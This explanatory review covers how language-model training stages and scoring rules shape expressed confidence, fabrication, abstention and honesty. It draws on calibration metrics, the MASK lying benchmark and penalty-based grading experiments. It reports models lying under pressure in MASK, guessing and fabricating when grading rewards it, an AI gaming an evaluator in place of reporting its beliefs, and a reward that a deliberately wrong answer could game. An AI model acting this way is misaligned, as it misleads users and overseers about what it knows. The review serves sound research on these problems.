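# How Training Shifts Expressed Confidence, Fabrication and Honesty in Language Models

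## What is measured, and what moving together means

Developers train large language models in stages, and the later stages affect how a model presents its answers as well as which answers it can give. A model may sound sure or doubtful. When it lacks an answer, it may invent one or decline, and after a mistake it may admit the error or defend it. Training aimed at one of these behaviours might shift the others too. For instance, a model taught to sound decisive might start inventing more answers, and a model taught to say "I don't know" might admit its errors more readily. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how researchers define the behaviours, because they use words such as "honesty" and "hallucination" for quite different quantities.

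### How a language model is trained

Pretraining, the first stage, uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's numerical parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. No passage is labeled as true or false. The result, a base model, continues text and does not really answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

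Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, so it learns their tone as well as their content. In preference tuning, human raters, or a reward model that imitates them, compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model generates attempts, and training reinforces the ones that pass. When the reward depends only on a checked right answer, this is called correctness-only reinforcement learning.

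*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one model family from end to end. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, added 100 billion tokens of more selective text, extended the length of text the models could handle, and then ran all three later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150 thousand pairs for preference tuning. Building the base for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about 9.

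The Olmo team also released checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from each stage. Researchers can use them to look for the stage at which a behaviour changed, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does with Olmo and another open family, Apertus. This can show when the behaviour changed but doesn't fully explain why, because each stage brings both new data and a new method. The order of the stages also varies between models, with preference tuning coming before reinforcement learning in OLMo 2 and after it in Apertus 1.5.

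### Confidence, fabrication, abstention and error admission

Expressed confidence is how sure a model says it is or sounds. A model may express it as a number ("I am 80% sure") or with a word such as "certainly" or "possibly". Words are hard to score because their meanings vary. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, so experiments that convert hedges into probabilities involve a fair amount of guesswork.

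Internal confidence is the probability that a model's own computation assigns to an answer. Researchers can estimate it from token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) shows a model a question with a proposed answer and measures the probability it assigns to "True". Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer appeared. Their results show that expressed and internal confidence can differ. The models' stated percentages were consistently higher than their accuracy, while for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right.

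A fabrication, more often called a hallucination, is a false answer that a model gives as fact when it could have declined. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", both of which were wrong. All three could have abstained, which means declining to answer because of uncertainty.

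Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that names the wrong footballer and adds "but I am not totally sure" still counts as incorrect. A model could therefore learn to hedge every answer without changing its SimpleQA error rate.

Error admission is acknowledging that an earlier answer was wrong or an earlier attempt failed. Capitulation is giving up an answer when the user objects, whether or not the answer was wrong. The two look much the same from the outside, and a test that challenges only wrong answers cannot separate them, because a model that always backs down would get a perfect score.

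### Why a sincere mistake is not a lie

Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is right. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Whether the statement is actually false doesn't matter. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he has not lied even if there are no weapons. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied because he believed his statement was false.

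A model that repeats an error it picked up from its training text is in George's position. Fabrication is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for one researcher's birthday. The chatbot probably had no settled belief for those answers to contradict. Still, stating a date without qualification conveys a certainty that nothing in the model supports, and a person who knew they had a 1-in-365 chance of being right would presumably think the date false.

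The significance of finding that fabrication and dishonesty rise together therefore depends on whether the definition of honesty covers claims about one's own certainty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a broad definition that does, requiring both self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression (conveying that knowledge faithfully). Under this definition, a model that fabricates a lot is dishonest almost automatically, so the finding is close to a tautology. It would be a real discovery under the narrow definition, on which dishonesty means contradicting a belief.

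The narrow kind of honesty is also difficult to train for. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather, with developers who can check its answers about rainfall but not about sunshine. The AI could do well on rainfall either by reporting its beliefs or by working out which answers the evaluator would mark as correct. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training succeeds in practice, but it is a good reason not to infer honesty from a rise in correct answers.

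### One hundred questions

Suppose three models take a 100-question test, and each knows the answers to the same 60 questions. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B declines 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't know and 5 of the 60 it does. Model C gives the same answers as Model A but adds "I am 60% sure" to each one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
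|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 40% |

Researchers use all three percentages. "Fabrication rate" means the simplest one, the share of all questions answered wrongly, unless a study sets its own denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer fully correctly, which is how a model with a respectable score can have a "hallucination rate" of 81%. SimpleQA's "correct given attempted" is the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

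The gap between two models' fabrication rates depends on which questions are counted, as OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so it fabricated nearly three times as often across all questions. The gap is smaller among attempted questions, where o4-mini fabricated 76% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 54%. It is largest among questions not answered correctly, at 99% and 33%. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so none of these gaps measures the effect of a particular kind of training.

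Right, wrong and declined answers add up to 100, so extra abstentions must reduce the number of right answers, wrong answers or both. If Model A declined 35 questions at random, it would end up with about 39 right and 26 wrong. Its fabrication rate would fall from 40% to 26%, and its rate on the AA-Omniscience denominator from 100% to 43%, even though the abstentions had nothing to do with which questions it would get wrong. Only the share of wrong answers among attempts would stay at 40%. Model B's 15% on that measure is the evidence that B tends to decline questions it would have got wrong.

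### Scoring stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) sets out the usual measures. Each uses a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ between 0 and 1 for every answer $i$, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

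Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All of Model C's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is zero and it is perfectly calibrated. If Model A stated 90% every time, its ECE would be 0.30. Training it to state 60% instead would make it perfectly calibrated without removing any false answers.

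The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Model C scores 0.24, and Model A, at a constant 90%, scores 0.33. A model that gave every right answer 100% confidence and every wrong answer 0% would score 0. C scores above 0 because it gives every answer the same 60% confidence, which ECE does not penalize at all.

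Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer $x^+$ carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one $x^-$, where $\hat{s}$ is the confidence score:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

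With ties counted as half, Model C gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Another model might state 95% confidence in each of its 60 right answers and 85% in each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be 0.37 and its Brier score 0.29, worse than C's. Users who knew the pattern could filter out every error, but the stated percentages would badly mislead anyone who took them literally.

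Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note another weakness of ECE, which is that its value depends on how one draws the bins. Abstention complicates all three measures. Model B gives no confidence on the 35 questions it declined, so comparing A's calibration with B's means comparing results on two different sets of questions, unless the experimenters force B to answer. Good calibration also does not establish honesty. If C's internal confidence were 95% on some questions and 10% on others, its steady "60%" would misreport both.

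Developers rarely publish any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

### The MASK benchmark

Measuring honesty in the narrow sense requires knowing what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,500 test cases built around this requirement. Each case concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example in a press statement. They then ask the question neutrally three times, without the pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's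 belief. A second language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, MASK counts it as a lie. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the belief with the facts.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of pressure. In one, called "doubling down", the model has already produced a falsehood and must stand by it or take it back, which comes close to error admission. The rest of MASK measures neither error admission nor expressed confidence. MASK also mostly leaves out fabrication, because a model whose neutral answers disagree with one another counts as having "no belief" and so cannot lie. The chatbot that gave three birthdays for one man would be in this category.

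Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models from five families, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), about as one would expect, while honesty fell (−0.60). The correlation with honesty is weaker evidence than it looks, because models in the same family share data and methods and are hardly independent cases. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty to design decisions and fine-tuning, not to scale alone. To check the lie labels, they later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases.

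MASK scores also depend on how evasive replies are counted. The original honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model could raise it by learning to give evasive replies instead of lying. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the share of honest replies, so evasive replies lower the score. It reports 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it tested.

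### Three senses of moving together

Co-movement means that training aimed at one trait changes another, and that the change recurs across models or runs. Claims that two traits "go together" often rest on a weaker relationship than this or suggest a stronger one, and each relationship requires different evidence.

A shared shift in averages means that both traits have changed after some training. Showing this takes several runs, with both traits measured before and after training on the same questions. It also takes a control model given a similar amount of neutral training, since almost any fine-tuning disturbs a model a little. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the controls. It reports rewarding a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then comparing its calibration on a multiple-choice exam with that of the base model and a neutrally fine-tuned one.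 ECE rose by 0.006 over the base model, with a p-value of 0.38, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Despite the paper's title, the rise is small and compatible with no shift at all. Even when both averages do shift, different answers may have changed for each trait. For example, a model might become more confident about history and fabricate more about chemistry.

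A correlation across models means that models high on one trait tend to be high (or low) on the other. Measuring it requires many models, preferably unrelated ones, and measures that mean the same thing for all of them. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, found a weak positive trend between factuality and honesty, with GPT-5 highest on factuality and lowest on honesty. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which ran MASK on 12 models to compare honesty with skill at a deception game, found GPT-5 among the high scorers on honesty. The two tests evidently measure different things, though both are called honesty. None of the correlations in *Lies We Can See* reached statistical significance, and the paper makes no causal claim. With 12 models, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual two-sided test, so the study could easily miss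 a moderate link. Even a strong correlation would not show what training does, because the models also differ in size, age and developer.

The strongest claim is that both traits have a common cause, a single factor in the training data or inside the model that drives them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) offers a candidate in persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track character traits. As training texts become more wrong, their projections onto the dishonesty and overconfidence directions both tend to rise. This is a correlation, and establishing a cause would also require showing that changing the candidate changes both traits, and that holding it fixed during training weakens the link between them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) runs the first of these tests on one trait. Pushing the activations of Llama-3.3-70B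 along an honesty direction raised its share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. If there is a common cause, the same push should also change fabrication or expressed confidence, and by more than a random push of equal size.

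## Why scoring rules push models to guess

One possible common cause is how developers score a model's answers. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false answers nearly unavoidable, and that right-or-wrong grading then rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Their argument is mostly mathematical and covers fabrication and abstention. Some further algebra extends it to expressed confidence. It does not cover error admission, because these scoring rules all grade a single answer and ignore what happens after a mistake.

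### Why pretraining produces false answers

A model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with recognising true ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort the pile, if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. A falsehood on the valid side is one that the model writes more often than if it picked falsehoods at random. A truth on the wrong side is one that it seldom writes, which leaves room for falsehoods. Poor sorting therefore implies poor writing:

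$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model's output is false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model and the training data produce statements above the cutoff. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the text better. A small $\delta$ is a kind of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole texts, and a model can have it and still state its confidence inaccurately.

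A model that never saw somebody's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, because no pattern connects a name to a date. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues build their proof on an estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, that the share of items appearing only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then roughly a fifth of future questions will concern birthdays the model never saw. A model that imitates the text faithfully will give those people a birthday about as often as the text would, and the date will nearly always be wrong.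 The birthdays it saw once need not be among its errors, since it may have memorised them. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the bound already allows for them.

The guarantee is weak for small datasets because its largest correction term is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With 20% of facts seen once and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. The share of facts seen once also doesn't explain every fabrication. Many pages usually mention the same book or article, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

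This does not make fabrication permanent. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI notes that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate, though it would imitate text poorly. Later training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour, so the argument needs a second part to explain why fabrication persists.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

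Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including an abstention, scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, even if $p$ is only one in 365.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, and nine of them give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply such as "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations, so a bluff may still score better than admitting ignorance. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and HELM, a large collection of tests behind one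 of the leaderboards, also has less prominent tests on which "I don't know" can be the correct answer.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how much guessing can raise accuracy. On SimpleQA, with no mention of scoring in the prompt, o4-mini was again slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% right against 16.0%) but far more often wrong (76.8% against 20.8%). When the prompt explained that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose about 6 points to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini, and its error rate rose about 56 points to 76.7%.

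This was a change of prompt, so it doesn't establish that grading taught either model its habits. Kalai and colleagues argue, but have not measured, that developers end up selecting for guessing because they choose data, architectures and algorithms by benchmark scores. Correctness-only reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly, because its training reward, like those scores, depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong.

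*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says that the right-or-wrong reward encourages "overconfident guessing". The algebra supports the claim about guessing but not the one about overconfidence, because a model that answers and adds "I am 10% sure" gets the same reward as one that gives the same answer and adds "I am certain". The reward fails to correct overconfidence, but something else has to produce it, such as graders who prefer assured answers.

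### A penalty that makes abstaining pay

The classic remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Answering pays when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \iff p > t$$

At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer has an expected score of $+0.6$.

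In the earlier hypothetical example, the penalty moves the more cautious Model B, with 55 right answers and 10 wrong, ahead of Model A, with 60 right and 40 wrong.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A's total | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −35 |

A penalty of just over a sixth of a point per wrong answer would be enough to put B ahead of A. At $t = 0.9$, both would score higher by declining every question. Model C, which differs from A only in stating its confidence, gets the same totals as A because the penalty acts on abstention and fabrication and does not affect stated confidence.

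A rule that gives $t$ for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses another equivalent version, which gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, so the expected score of answering is $p - t$.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration at once

Stated confidence needs a term of its own. Damani and colleagues, who also trained models this way, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$. They then subtract the Brier loss from the ordinary reward. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is $R = c - (q-c)^2$. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

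$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears when the model reports $q = p$, and any other report lowers the expected score. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.36 on average if the model reports 60% confidence, and 0.27 if it reports 90%. With an honest report, the expected score is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model still scores best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. In theory, a developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and calibration.

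This doesn't work with every scoring rule that rewards honest reports. One might worry that a model would deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, since its confidence would then be perfect. Under the Brier version this earns 0, less than any answer with some chance of being right. Replace the Brier loss with a logarithmic score, and the expected reward at the honest report becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

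An answer with a 50% chance of being right now earns about $-0.19$ on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for correctness from 1 point to 5 shrinks this range to answers below about 2%, but no finite reward closes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) proves that a logarithmic reward makes honest confidence reports optimal for a given answer, but that property gives a model no reason to choose a good answer.

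The Brier reward is closely related to the penalty rule. Suppose the confidence $q$ commits the model to answering at every threshold below $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. Adding up the rescaled penalty scores over all thresholds and doubling the result gives

$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2$$

which is the reward used by Damani and colleagues. Stating a low confidence is thus a way of abstaining at most thresholds at once. It isn't the same as declining, though. Since $p^2$ is positive for any $p$ above zero, answering with an honest "5%" always beats an abstention worth nothing. A model could maximise this reward and still, like Model C, answer every question. The incentives for calibration and for abstention are separable on paper.

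### Stating the penalty in the prompt

No single penalty for errors suits every use. Inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a safeguard that samples two responses and abstains if they disagree. With no stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro). With a stated rule, it improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, the comparison is less informative because the safeguard picked the better of the two responses instead of abstaining.

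Without the safeguard, the models followed the stated rule poorly. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

A rise in abstention may not be a response to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the size of the stated threshold separately from the wording that offers abstention. The main tests used 12 checkpoints from three training stages of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 short factual questions on which the models abstained.

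| Prompt | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At $t = 0.75$, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it, even though a model that followed the rule could only abstain more. The 91% alone therefore does not show that the models abstained because of the three-point penalty.

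The flat second row could be correct behaviour if a model believed it had less than a 50% chance on nearly every question, since it should then abstain at all three thresholds. Abstention was also already at 93%, with little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either, where there was plenty of room. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed belief about their chances can justify. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on up to 40% for one checkpoint.

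Moon also showed each model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, compared with 0.18 on an abstract version with no question attached. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded much more clearly to a supplied probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, their abstention rate changed by less than 4 points, so being able to apply the rule evidently isn't enough to make a model use it.

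*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that stated penalties had little effect. It told GPT-5 mini that it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 points lifts that threshold above 99%, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points lowered the share to 28.5%. The model should then have abstained every time, but it still gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it had given before. Under the full I-CALM prompt, the model answered 56% of questions when asked for a confidence figure and only 25% when not asked.

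*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varied the stated penalty from half a point to two points. According to Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. The instruction may also explain GPT-5-mini's sudden increase in guessing on SimpleQA, because that prompt changed both the instruction to abstain and the score.

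### From incentives to habits

The derivations all assume a test-taker that knows its chance of being right and chooses the option with the highest expected score. Terven and colleagues note that the penalty rule "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success". The derivations also don't show how a model will behave outside the questions it trained on. A model rewarded for guessing at mathematics problems might learn to guess about everything or only about mathematics, and both habits would get the same reward during training.

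Moon's comparison of training stages suggests that the incentives should be considered separately. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the mean probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose in all four model families, by about 9 points on average, while scores under the stated penalty rule improved in all four. This evidence is only observational, and it concerns internal confidence.

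Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, based on a corrected estimate of the model's own chance of being right. At the unseen threshold of 0.3 it should have answered more often than at 0.5, but it answered 17% of questions instead of 31%. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered less often as the threshold rose, with 64% of questions answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at 0.75, although the stated penalty hadn't changed.

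The two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. That was a single run, and all of these are small models trained with one method. But both models had the same scoring rule, so the rule alone can't explain why one learned to follow it better.

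## Preference tuning and correctness-only reinforcement learning

Experiments are needed to find out what ordinary training does, because the algebra of scoring rules shows only what a model could gain by guessing. The simplest experiments compare a model before and after a stage of training. Most of these comparisons measure confidence, and only a few measure abstention.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

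When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published calibration plots for the base model and for the finished model, which had also undergone preference tuning with reinforcement learning. Both plots used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and treated the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the finished model, or from under one percentage point to about seven. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and acknowledges that post-training reduced calibration.

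GPT-4 had probably not just lost knowledge. OpenAI reports that the reinforcement learning did not improve its exam performance but greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. GPT-4's internal confidence therefore became less reliable while the model repeated fewer of these misconceptions. The plots don't show how certain GPT-4 would say it was, or whether it would decline to answer.

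The training objective probably explains much of the change. If 70% of texts continue a sentence one way and 30% another, a model in pretraining does best by assigning those probabilities. In preference tuning, it does best by always producing the answer with the higher reward, so its probabilities no longer need to match any frequency. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this by comparing three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, whose training loss is lowest when probabilities are accurate, were better calibrated.

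Some of this damage is easy to undo. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195 for a model after DPO. Temperature scaling, which uses a single factor to flatten the model's probabilities without changing its top answer, lowered this to 0.113. Fine-tuning with calibration as an explicit goal lowered it to 0.024. When the training optimised calibration alone, ECE fell close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25% because the model had moved towards random guessing.

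Users rarely see token probabilities, so a tuned model's stated confidence matters more to them. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared stated and internal confidence in five tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. They estimated internal confidence from ten sampled answers to each question. To get stated confidence, they asked the model for an answer and the probability that the answer was right. The table gives the ECE on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA.

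| Model and confidence measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sampled | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated for each of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, sampled | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1, stated | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than confidence estimated by sampling, especially when the model had to consider several possible answers first. There were exceptions, such as Claude 1, and how the model was asked also mattered. On SciQ, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.234 when given with the answer and 0.340 when requested in a second turn, compared with 0.256 for sampling. Tian and colleagues did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results show which signal to use with a tuned model but not whether tuning made stated confidence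 better or worse.

### Do raters and reward models penalise doubt?

Preference tuning starts from human ratings, which could introduce a bias against expressing doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the datasets behind one open reward model for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and of doubt ("maybe"). Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Certainty was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters apparently had a mild dislike of hedging and no particular liking for assurance. But the hedged answers may have been rejected partly because they were worse, since people and models both tend to hedge when they are unsure.

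The reward model's scores showed a much clearer pattern. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies consisting only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. Plain statements also sound sure. In a small experiment with 25 people, participants relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty.

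*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that an unbiased reward model should score a correct answer without a hedge highest, followed by a correct answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer without one. In its tests, reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the same bias using numerical confidence scores. They first compared two pairs of released models, each pair being one model before and after preference tuning. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer to a multiple-choice question. The scores were fairly spread out before tuning and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

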